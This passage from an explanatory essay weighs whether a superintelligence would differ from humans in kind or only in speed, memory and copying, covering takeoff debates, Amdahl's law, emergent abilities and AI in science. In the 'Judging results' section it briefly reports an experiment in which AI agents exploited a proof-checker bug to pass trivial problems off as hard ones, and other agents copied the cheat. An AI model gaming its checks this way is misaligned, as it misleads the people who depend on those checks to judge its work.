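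The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered this argument in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018), which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, science or accumulating culture. A chimpanzee's survival depends mostly on other things, so simple changes that would have greatly improved these skills could have gone unused for millions of years. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, even if their group gains a great deal. When circumstances changed and selection began to favor these skills, they improved quickly.

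Suppose breeders select dogs for speed for a century and then start selecting for sense of smell. The dogs' sense of smell will improve abruptly, but this is no reason to expect a sudden jump in speed, which the breeders have been improving all along. Christiano thinks the usefulness of AI is like the dogs' speed. Developers want useful systems at every stage, so they should make the simple improvements early, and usefulness should rise fairly steadily.

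Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021 without reaching agreement. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* finds Christiano's argument plausible but far from conclusive. It considers three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced culture, and estimates the chance that each is the most important: culture would not have been much use to them (40%), evolution did not select for it directly (45%), or it was too complex for them to evolve (15%). Only the lack of direct selection fits Christiano's account well. If culture becomes useful or achievable only once a species' other abilities are advanced enough, an AI could also gain an important skill suddenly once its other skills were in place, even if its developers had been working steadily towards it.

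The essay also puts the chance that developers will promptly find every simple improvement at only 30%. AI researchers, for example, neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. Someone watching chimpanzees before any species had cumulative culture would probably not have guessed how valuable such culture would be. A commenter replies in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* that simple changes must have been available, since humans did evolve, and that what matters is whether AI developers would overlook similar ones.

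The claim that developers select for usefulness throughout has another problem. Developers choose which systems to build and sell by how useful they are, but they do not write the abilities in by hand. A training process adjusts the system to do well on something easy to measure. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, for example, and hoped that broader skills would come with it. A skill that nobody is measuring could appear suddenly in such a system, much as science did in apes.

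Christiano's argument shows that we can't directly infer a jump in AI capability from the jump between apes and humans. A jump in a capability that nothing was selecting for is little evidence of how a capability will grow when thousands of engineers are trying to raise it. AI progress could still be uneven, because developers can miss things and training can produce surprises.

### An AI that begins with human culture

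Early hominids had very little culture to learn from, so being good at learning it gave them little advantage, and without good learners culture could not grow. Once culture and the ability to learn it both began to improve, each drove the other. The training data of language models, by contrast, has included a large part of what humanity has written down, so from the beginning developers could reward the ability to use culture.

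Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities took off because culture let people pass on what they learned. Before that, most of what an animal learned in its lifetime was lost when it died. AI training doesn't have this limit, since developers can save whatever a system has learned and build on it. This removes one of the main reasons to expect AI to repeat the human leap, because much of the rise from stone tools to rockets came from growth in stored knowledge, which AI systems receive at the start.

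Yudkowsky's argument still holds in a narrower form. The bonobo and the child both grew up with human language, yet the child became able to say far more. Likewise, one AI system could learn much more than another from the same text if it had enough capacity to find patterns that the other missed. That gap would be due entirely to the difference between the systems. It is harder to say whether the gap would open suddenly, because there are no living species between bonobos and humans to show how ability rises with capacity.

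The difference also supports Christiano's argument, but mostly for AI up to human level. Human writing contains what people already know, and to go far beyond that an AI must make its own discoveries and build on them. The closest counterpart to the beginning of human culture might therefore come later, when AI systems that have relied mainly on human knowledge begin steadily adding to a store of their own. Christiano could reply that developers, unlike evolution, have good reason to work on this ability early, so it should arrive in stages. His reply depends on the early stages being useful. Chimpanzees that copy skills a little more accurately than their neighbours still lose nearly all of them within a few generations. If AI systems likewise gain little from their own discoveries until they can check and keep nearly all of them, the change could still be abrupt.

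## How far speed, copying and memory alone can go

Even if a superintelligence would differ from humans only in degree, as DragonGod suspects, it could be far ahead in practice, because humans think under tight limits that machines mostly escape. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) describes three: people have little time to learn, a single brain to think with, and no way to copy what is in one brain into another.

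A person learns everything they know from less than a million hours of experience. Griffiths estimates that someone talking without a break would need more than 5,000 years to produce as much text as GPT-3 learned from. Griffiths argues that limits on experience, computation and communication shaped human thought. Early humans could not safely meet thousands of tigers before learning to recognise one, so people learn from a few examples. They break problems into subgoals because a brain can do only so much computing, and they rely on language, teaching and scientific journals because they cannot copy their knowledge directly into another brain.

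The Rubik's cube shows how a machine without these limits might differ. Computer calculations have shown that every position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure, and listing them takes a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves. Their methods use subgoals, such as finishing one side first, and fit in a short booklet. With enough computing power, a machine can plan to the end without subgoals, which may be why Go experts find some AI moves alien. But people can solve the cube too, so thinking in an alien way does not necessarily let a machine achieve anything that humans cannot.

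Escaping human limits may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate only slowly. A machine that exchanges raw data quickly may need abstractions less, and may never learn to form them.

### What each advantage does for one hard problem

Genewein and colleagues list the advantages that digital minds have over biological ones. These advantages all grow as computers improve, and each helps in a different way on a single hard problem.

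Higher **processing speed** reduces the time every chain of reasoning takes. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's figures, which say that computer components can be ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. A mind built from them would not necessarily think faster by the same factor, since it might need more steps for each thought. Thinking faster also does not make the thoughts better, as Vinge's fast dog illustrates.

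**Bandwidth**, the rate at which a mind takes in and puts out information, matters most at the start. Suppose 10,000 papers are relevant to a problem. Someone who reads one an hour for 2,000 hours a year needs five years to read them all, while today's language models can take in several books in seconds.

**Working memory** determines how much of that reading the mind can use at once. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.6 and Claude models can work with about a million tokens of text at a time. At 10,000 tokens per paper, that is 100 papers, far more than a person can keep in mind but only 1% of the 10,000 papers. Genewein and colleagues also say that today's models still handle very long texts poorly.

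**Exact copying** reproduces an AI along with everything it has learned. If an AI is working on a proof and any of 1,000 next steps might work, 1,000 copies that already understand the attempt can each try one. A mathematician who wanted the same help would have to brief 1,000 colleagues. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists the years it takes to train a scientist among the delays that AI currently does little to reduce. Once an AI could do a scientist's job, copying it would remove that delay.

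With **shared learning**, when one copy explores a dead end, the others don't have to. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger may not be a bad outcome for a system that can first send its data to another copy. Identical copies can also combine the changes that training makes to their neural networks. However, Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's decisions does not always contain enough information to learn how to make them.

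An AI can also move to a new computer, so it could work on a problem for longer than a human career and switch to faster hardware partway through.

### Matching tens of thousands of experts

Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that could beat tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 30,000 experts, that means doing 300,000 years of work in one year. This would take 300,000 expert-level AIs running at human speed, or 3,000 running a hundred times faster, provided they worked together as well as the experts.

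Such numbers are plausible. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company that could run 300 of these AIs today could run 300,000 in three years. They argue that millions of fast human-level systems could amount to superintelligence, even if none of them was a "vastly super-human genius". The systems could divide up problems as companies and research fields do, but communicate much faster. For example, an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every worker, without the layers of managers a human one needs.

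One weakness in the argument is that its AGI matches the median human, and a million people of median ability would not do the work of a physics department. A possible reply is that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, and that developers could train one copy as a specialist and then run as many copies as they needed.

Only some tasks suit a group. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams on six benchmarks, giving both the same amount of computing. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts. At a planning task in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Because the teams had no extra computing, these results show the effect of splitting up the work rather than what a much larger group could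 achieve.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that four agents together needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to get the same result, but could theoretically finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents helped only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. Human teams lose efficiency in a similar way as they grow, so these losses alone do not put AIs behind an equally large group of experts, and the AIs would still be faster.

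Copies may have too much in common, however. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that copies of one model share its biases, and suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than 100 copies of Einstein would have. Trammell expects AI teams to become more varied than human ones eventually, because artificial networks are easier to alter than brains. Managing the teams may also be easier than it looked. Mollick (2026) had expected that people would need to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies, but reports in *The Dot and the Swarm* that AI systems were learning to organise the work themselves.

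### Work that has to wait its turn

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a fraction *S* of the original time goes on work that does not speed up, and the rest becomes *N* times faster, then

$$
\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{S + \dfrac{1-S}{N}}
$$

When *S* is 10% and *N* is a million, the job finishes just under ten times faster. However large *N* is, the speedup can't exceed 1/*S*, which is ten here, so a ten-year project would still take at least a year.

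*S* depends on which advantage the AI has. Suppose a ten-year project consists of one year of waiting for experiments, three years of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, and six years of work that people can divide up.

| | Waiting | Step-by-step reasoning | Divisible work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human-speed mind | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| A million human-speed copies | 1 year | 3 years | a few minutes | 4 years |
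| One mind a thousand times faster | 1 year | 1 day | 2 days | 1 year and 3 days |

Speed helps with both kinds of thinking, while copies help only with work that can be divided. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one.

Existing systems face the same limit. According to its announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 copies of itself and so finish a task up to 4.5 times faster. Amdahl's formula gives this speedup for 100 agents if about 21% of the work cannot be divided, although the overhead of coordinating them may explain some of the shortfall from a 100-fold speedup.

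Physical work is harder to speed up. Trammell imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would fail no matter how many of them there were, because they have to build and test each improvement before they can design the next. Simulations can replace some tests, but Genewein and colleagues note that nobody can simulate living things, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace every real experiment. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* also lists delays from legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to genetic data, and peer review. Institutions could shorten those delays, but they cannot speed up cell division.

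Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, drops that assumption for modern computing. A group with almost unlimited time to think would probably run the project differently. It might spend a century of thought on designing each experiment and then need half as many, which would cut the total to about six months, a reduction that no further increase in speed could achieve. How much time this could save depends on the field, and pure mathematics has hardly any waiting to remove.

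### Searches that grow exponentially

Some problems would defeat a fast mind even if it never had to wait. Solving a problem often means searching through sequences of choices, and the number of sequences multiplies with every step. If there are *b* options at each step, a mind that can examine *N* positions can look ahead about

$$
d = \frac{\log N}{\log b}
$$

steps. With ten options per step and a trillion positions, *d* is 12. Making the mind a million times faster lets it examine 10¹⁸ positions, but *d* rises only to 18.

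If the mind ran at the same speed but used a better method, one that cut the options worth considering at each step from ten to about 3.2 (the square root of ten), it could look 24 steps ahead by examining the same trillion positions. The old method would need a trillion times more computing to look that far.

A chess program that uses alpha-beta pruning stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already found. The program still chooses the same move as a full search would, and in the best case it examines only roughly the square root of the number of positions.

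Better methods can therefore help more than extra computing power. Genewein and colleagues say that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess, and that the large gains come from rules of thumb, simplified models and learned estimates of how good a position is. But most such methods rely on assumptions about which options are worth considering. If those assumptions wrongly exclude the only option that works, more computing power will not find it, and a different method is needed.

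Adding computing power has also brought steeply diminishing returns in training language models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord says that each halving of the remaining error takes about a million times more computing power. Letting a trained model think for longer has limits too. METR (2026) describes a common practice of reporting a model's score at the level of spending beyond which the score rises little. Genewein and colleagues expect the gains from today's methods of using extra thinking time to level off well before those methods could turn an AGI into a superintelligence.

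So a speed superintelligence that used only human methods would gain surprisingly little on problems like these. But it would have far more time than people to look for better methods. People could then learn many of those methods, as computer science students learn alpha-beta pruning, so this kind of lead would not necessarily involve a gap in understanding.

### When more time or memory brings a new ability

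A speed advantage can let an AI do things that a person would never finish. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, suggests looking for tasks that would take a person more than 120 years to learn. Suppose every lesson in a subject were easy, but it took 150 years of study to reach the point where new discoveries are possible. Nobody would live long enough to make one, while an AI that learned a hundred times faster would reach that point in 18 months. Dividing the subject among several people would not help if the next discovery required one person to know all of it. Someone who lived long enough could still learn the subject, so the gap would exist only in practice, but no living person could tell it from a gap in principle.

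Memory can have thresholds as well, such as the four or five items in Cantlon and Piantadosi's model, but a group can sometimes make up for its members' small memories. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, finds that a single AI agent on a long task tends to either lose track of the overall goal or do worse on the details. In Cursor's groups, planners never write code and workers never plan, so no agent has to keep both the goal and the details in mind. This should work less well when a good plan depends on a detail that only a worker has seen.

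### Emergent abilities in language models

Language models provide some direct evidence about whether an increase in quantity can produce a new ability. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. They listed 137 examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a case from another study in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

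In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all of them are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets about 0.1% of answers right. At 80% per digit it gets 11%, and at 95% it gets 60%. The model improves steadily, but its score seems to jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, they found smooth progress.

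Berti and colleagues doubt that partial credit measures arithmetic well. If the right answer is 9724 and a model gives 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also cite studies in which sudden jumps remained under smoother scoring. In 2025, for example, Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of fact-filled biographies into a large collection of web text. Models below a certain size learned almost none of the facts, and the change at that size was sharp even on a continuous measure of error. However, Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks that same year and found only gradual changes.

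A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues may reconcile these findings. They trained at least 200 small models at each size, varying only the random seed, which sets details such as a model's starting values. Near the critical size, the models fell into two groups: those that had learned the task and those that hadn't. The chance of success rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump, while a survey of thousands of models would show a gradual rise.

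*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. David Krakauer and colleagues argue that test scores cannot settle the dispute, because real emergence requires a network to reorganise itself around a simpler internal mechanism. Berti and colleagues say that researchers have not yet checked for such a mechanism in most of the 137 cases.

Whether the change is sudden matters for predicting AI progress, but it matters less for whether quantity can produce new abilities. Both sides accept that the largest model could add three-digit numbers reliably and the smallest could not. Schaeffer's explanation also suggests how steady improvement could have dramatic results. One wrong step invalidates a proof, so a mind that makes slightly fewer mistakes per step may be able to complete long proofs that it never could before.

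However, the new abilities appeared in larger models that developers had trained from scratch. Running the 6-billion-parameter model faster, or running a million copies of it, would not have given it the larger model's skill at addition. This is therefore better evidence for Cantlon and Piantadosi's claim about bigger brains than for the power of speed and copying. And people already had the abilities in question, such as addition and translation.

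## Reasons to expect AI to be better or worse suited than humans to science

Faster thinking, a larger memory and the ability to copy itself would help an AI with almost any intellectual work. Science might suit an AI better or worse than other work because it consists of several different jobs: choosing problems, proposing explanations, deriving their predictions, running experiments, judging the results and passing on what was learned. An AI could be far ahead of people at one of these jobs and behind at another.

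*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) discusses Einstein's account of the middle of the scientific process, where scientists form theories and test them. He held that no logical path leads from experience to a theory's principles. Scientists reach the principles by an intuitive jump, then deduce consequences and compare them with experience. AI systems now contribute to every one of these steps, but researchers disagree about whether an AI can make the intuitive jump.

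### Evolution did not select people for science

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". If mental ability rises slowly over millions of years, and a species starts a civilisation soon after it reaches some minimum ability, it will still be close to that minimum when it starts. Humans would then be only just able to do science.

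Deutsch gives some of the best support for this view of the brain, although he denies that a higher kind of mind could exist. He points out that our ancestors made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, even though they could think. A typical generation saw no benefit from innovation, so the ability to innovate can have given little or no evolutionary advantage. Deutsch thinks human brains evolved to preserve knowledge by copying it accurately, and that early societies preserved it partly by suppressing new ideas. If he is right, scientists use brains that evolved for nearly the opposite of science.

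The long delay also weakens Bostrom's argument. If people had minds like ours tens of thousands of years before the first cities, something other than mental ability was holding them back, and they may have been well above the minimum needed for civilisation by the time it began. Even if humans are at the minimum, that does not show how much higher ability can go. Deutsch would add that universal explainers can reach any explanation, whatever evolution selected them for.

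AI developers, by contrast, can select for research ability directly, by setting a model thousands of research problems and reinforcing whatever leads to good answers. This should help most in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds, and least in fields where scientists need decades to find out whether an idea was good.

### What olympiad scores show about ability

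If the best human scientists were close to the limit of useful ability, they should achieve little more than very good scientists do. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) provides some evidence on this from mathematics. It matched the scores of 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000 to records of PhDs, publications, citations and prizes. Contestants are under 20 and can score up to 42 points on six problems.

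One study of International Mathematical Olympiad contestants found that, after adjusting for country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of getting a mathematics PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Ten extra points, slightly less than one standard deviation, would correspond to roughly 30% more publications and 50% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than those on easier ones. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with PhDs from the ten leading mathematics departments.

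These results suggest that ability still makes a large difference near the top of the human range. But about 78% of the contestants never got a mathematics PhD, so part of the increase in publications comes from high scorers being more likely to become mathematicians. The Fields Medal also exaggerates differences in ability, because usually at most four people win it every four years, and someone only slightly worse than a winner may get nothing. Only about ten people in the sample won one, so the fifty-fold figure is imprecise.

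Agarwal and Gaule do not claim that the scores measure innate talent, since practice also raises them. Circumstances matter too, as contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% less than contestants from rich countries with the same score. A study of people cannot show whether the returns to ability continue above the human range, but this one is evidence against their running out within that range, at least in a field where nobody has to wait for experiments.

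### Choosing problems

Research taste is skill at choosing which problems, hypotheses and experiments are worth pursuing. People acquire it slowly because a scientist who spends five years on each major problem will choose only about eight in a forty-year career, and may not learn for years whether a choice was good. An AI could study the records of a million projects. But scientists rarely publish their failures or explain why they abandoned a problem, so the records leave out much of what an AI would need to learn.

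Training an AI by letting it choose its own problems would be slow. Genewein and colleagues note that open-ended goals such as scientific progress give little feedback, which makes improvement slow and noisy.

Taste also has to carry over to new subjects, since the most valuable problems are often unlike earlier ones. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in autumn 2025 that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, AI may be worse than people at choosing problems even though it has read far more. But Sutskever was describing the models of the time. Human brains are physical systems that generalise well, so physics doesn't prevent a machine from doing the same.

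Deutsch's objection is more basic. He thinks no fixed objective can guide the search for understanding, because scientists often revise their aims as they learn. He expects that developers who want to create a program that thinks will have to stop training programs to meet a testable objective. But evolution also selected for something fixed, the number of surviving descendants, and it produced people who choose to study prime numbers, so training for one objective can evidently produce a mind that pursues others.

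### Proposing explanations

In *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy argues that language models cannot make Einstein's jump. He distinguishes three types of reasoning. A person can use **deduction** to conclude from "metals expand when heated" and "this rail is metal" that the rail will expand in the sun. Someone who has seen many metals expand can reach the general rule by **induction**. Proposing that heat is the motion of particles too small to see is **abduction**, the invention of an explanation that neither the rule nor the observations contain.

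Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. The main example is Einstein's idea that someone in free fall cannot feel gravity, which led to general relativity. Einstein had few relevant observations to generalise from, and the idea did not follow from any earlier theory. As *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) explains, Zahavy attributes the idea to Einstein's ability to imagine being inside a falling lift, and language models have no bodily experience to draw on.

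The same paper describes an opposing view, which Jürgen Schmidhuber developed in 2008. On this view, discovery is compression, the search for the shortest rule or program that accounts for the observations. Newton's laws, for example, replace long tables of planetary positions with a few equations. If all discovery is like this, AI needs to get better at something it already does rather than acquire a new type of reasoning.

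Mathematics is a difficult case for the claim that scientific jumps require bodily experience, because mathematical objects cannot be felt. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) quotes Zahavy's answer that mathematicians run their simulations in "the abstract landscape of formal systems". But a computer can simulate a formal system too. If such simulation is enough for a jump in mathematics, a lack of bodily experience cannot be what prevents AI from making one.

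Tests have so far covered only part of the jump. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) gave models problems whose stated constraints ruled out each model's usual answer, and several models found a correct one instead. Einstein, however, had to come up with the constraints himself. AI systems have also proposed hypotheses that turned out to be right. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula in particle physics that another model then proved, according to Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), and laboratories have confirmed some predictions of Google's Co-Scientist. These systems made new guesses, but expressed them in concepts that people already had.

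A machine that guesses will also make many mistakes. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from a 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about why language models state falsehoods. Under the theorem's assumptions, a model cannot distinguish unseen truths from the far more numerous unseen falsehoods, so it has essentially no chance of making a discovery. The paper replaces one assumption, supposing instead that discoveries lie on a fairly small frontier of plausible conjectures, and proves a limit on the ratio of discoveries to errors there. For example, if 1 in 100 of these conjectures is true and a model cannot distinguish it from the rest, the model will produce about 99 errors for every discovery.

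A high error rate would not by itself distinguish AI from human scientists. Deutsch, who thinks all knowledge comes from guessing and criticism, expects most guesses to be wrong at first. Google DeepMind (2026) built a mathematics system, Aletheia, that works similarly. One part proposes a solution and another checks it, and the system then accepts the solution, revises it or starts again. Deutsch could reply that checking a solution falls short of real criticism, which includes questioning the problem itself.

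Two minds can use the same method of guessing and checking with very different success, so a shared method does not imply Deutsch's conclusion that AI can be ahead only in speed and memory. Suppose one mind makes 1,000 guesses for every good one, and another makes ten. If both guess and check at the same speed, the second will make discoveries a hundred times faster. This would be a gap in practice, since people might still reach every one of these discoveries eventually.

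### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, has proposed a limit that would affect AI but not humans. His hypothesis, called the abstraction barrier, is that AI trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues explain that today's models learn concepts such as force from text, after people have already extracted them from the world. A model can combine these concepts faster than any human, but it may be unable to add to them.

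If the barrier exists, people have an ability that AI lacks, so the difference in kind favours humans. Genewein and colleagues think a large group of AIs might still become superintelligent, but only through speed, numbers and memory.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on as much text as usual, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

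The prediction is plausible, but it does not distinguish AI from humans. A group of brilliant people locked in a library in 1650 would probably not have found general relativity either. People needed more than two centuries to get there from Newton, and during that time they measured planetary orbits, built electrical equipment and tested many wrong theories. A fair test would give the model and a group of people the same texts and instruments, and enough time.

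Researchers have begun training models on old texts, but these are still too weak for such a test. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one of the largest, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that even the largest of these models recall only a modest fraction of the historical events they should know about. Another such model, TypewriterLM, does about as well on school science questions as GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. If a model this weak failed to discover relativity, nobody could tell whether it failed because of a barrier or a general lack of ability.

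A success would be hard to interpret too, because modern knowledge can leak into the training text. *A Language Model from 1913* found that the two models with the best recall showed knowledge of up to 0.1% of later events by a strict standard, and 0.9% by a looser one. The leak is small, but a single passage about relativity could spoil the experiment. Asking a modern model to answer as if it were 1650 would be worse, because later knowledge can still affect its answers.

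Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) makes the philosophical argument for the barrier. It argues that computation is a way of describing a physical process, not a physical process in its own right. Voltages in a chip vary continuously, and they count as 0s and 1s only because someone has assigned them those values. Lerchner concludes that computation depends on a conscious agent who divides the world into meaningful symbols, and so cannot produce consciousness by itself.

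*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) stresses that this was mainly an argument about consciousness. The argument gives much less support to a claim about discovery. Even if an AI has no experiences and its symbols mean nothing to it, it might find a new quantity that improves predictions. Scientists could test those predictions without first deciding whether the AI understood them.

In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019), Ried, Eva and colleagues designed a simple program that learns from experience, infers that its surroundings have properties it cannot observe, and uses those properties to apply old knowledge to new situations. AlphaZero's chess concepts are a more impressive case, and *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) calls them "alien, but learnable".

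Neither example completely rules out the barrier. AlphaZero learned from its own games instead of human ones, so it does not show what a system trained on human text can do. People also gave it the board, the pieces and the rules, whereas Lerchner's hypothesis is about dividing up the physical world in the first place. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI may need to learn from raw sensor data and interact with its surroundings to do that.

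It is also unclear how often science needs a concept that is new in this strong sense. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes abstraction as creating building blocks that make new thoughts possible, not just summarising old thoughts. But people often make new blocks from existing ones. Darwin arrived at natural selection partly by combining what breeders knew about choosing animals with Thomas Malthus's argument that populations outgrow their food supply. An AI that could only recombine human concepts might therefore still produce ideas that people consider fundamentally new.

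### Deriving consequences and running experiments

Computers most clearly outperform people at working out what a theory predicts. They have calculated faster and more accurately than people for decades, and language models can now carry out many derivations that used to need a mathematician. The gap can be enormous in practice, but a person with unlimited time could follow the same steps.

Faster thinking does not shorten experiments. Genewein and colleagues point out that if new concepts have to be tested against the physical world, AI might improve only at the speed of empirical science, not at the speed of computing.

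Better design halved the number of experiments in the earlier example of a ten-year project, but the saving can be far larger. Suppose 1,000 explanations fit the evidence and each experiment takes a month. Someone who can rule out only one explanation at a time may need 999 experiments, which would take about 83 years if run one after another. If they could always design an experiment that rules out half of the remaining explanations, they would need only ten, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves fewer than one. The work would then take ten months, even though each experiment still takes a month.

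Real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so neatly, and a laboratory with enough equipment could run many of the slower researcher's tests at once. The example also assumes that the correct explanation is already on the list. But it shows how an AI could make discoveries faster than people even if both must wait for experiments to finish. Choosing better tests can save decades, although the length of each test still limits how much time can be saved.

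### Judging results

In mathematics, a proof checker can judge a result almost instantly, and an AI can learn from millions of such judgements. But the checker has to be sound. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Others objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but could not stop the cheating.

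Fields other than mathematics have nothing as fast as a proof checker. A biologist has to ask whether the samples were contaminated, whether the effect is large enough to matter and whether another laboratory would find it too. An AI could check every calculation and compare a result with everything else in the literature, which no reviewer has time to do. But if the AI that proposed an idea also judges it, the same mistaken assumption may affect both steps.

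People can add independent judgement, but they are slow. *The Socratic PAUSE* warns that AI may speed up discovery until results arrive faster than scientists can understand, audit or take responsibility for them. AI could then be better than people at producing results while science as a whole sped up much less. Automated checking would ease this problem where people have good reason to trust it.

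### Passing knowledge on

Every human generation has to relearn what earlier ones knew. In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, newcomers must either study for longer or specialise more narrowly. Jones found signs of both in American patent records, where over time inventors were older when they got their first patent, worked in larger teams and moved between fields less often.

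Longer training can greatly reduce the time a scientist has for research. A scientist who finishes training at 30 and retires at 65 has 35 years for research. If the field grows until training takes five years longer, the scientist loses a seventh of that time. Copies of a trained AI would avoid this loss.

Research gets harder as a field matures. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. Human institutions needed decades to train those extra people. Genewein and colleagues argue that if AI could do the work, with effective computing power growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same cost after about 15 months, though their experiments would still take time.

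More researchers may not produce many more discoveries. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader argues that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The reader blames scientists' limited attention, which means most papers in a large field have almost no effect. Another commenter, who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thinks the easy discoveries are gone. The first graphene experiments were simple and led to a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment might involve stacking graphene and boron nitride in perfectly clean layers and attaching wires in exact positions.

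The first reader's figures are unpublished and depend on which advances count as important. But it matters for AI which explanation is right, because an AI that can read every paper would largely escape the shortage of attention, while experiments that are difficult now would remain so.

An AI that has read everything could also connect fields whose members never read each other's work. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed medical papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reporting that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb and pale in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Nobody had connected the two findings. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a small clinical trial later supported the idea.

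If science has 10,000 specialities, there are about 50 million pairs of them, far too many for people to examine for missed connections. An AI could at least try, which would give it an advantage in practice but not in principle, since Swanson found one such connection without AI.

### How much room there is above human performance

All of these advantages would matter less if people were already close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that this is true of many important tasks. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where programs far surpass people because human limits on calculation matter a great deal. In many other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and they believe people are already near that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software,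 at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with people who have no AI. They point out that people have always become more capable by using tools, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. This is a reasonable point about who will have power, but it does not settle whether the people would still contribute anything. For example, a beginner who copies a chess program's moves plays as well as the program but contributes nothing.

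One reply is that people have often been wrong about where the limits are. According to one of its readers, the AI Futures Project argues that each field has had geniuses who seemed to have reached the limit of human potential, until someone better came along. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar point with the history of chess, and argues that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or likely soon will be.

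Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* examines forecasting in more detail. It uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0 and a perfect forecaster about 100. The figures are approximate:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Best general-purpose AI model | 20 |
| Best AI system built for forecasting | 30 |
| Professional human forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team | 40–50 |

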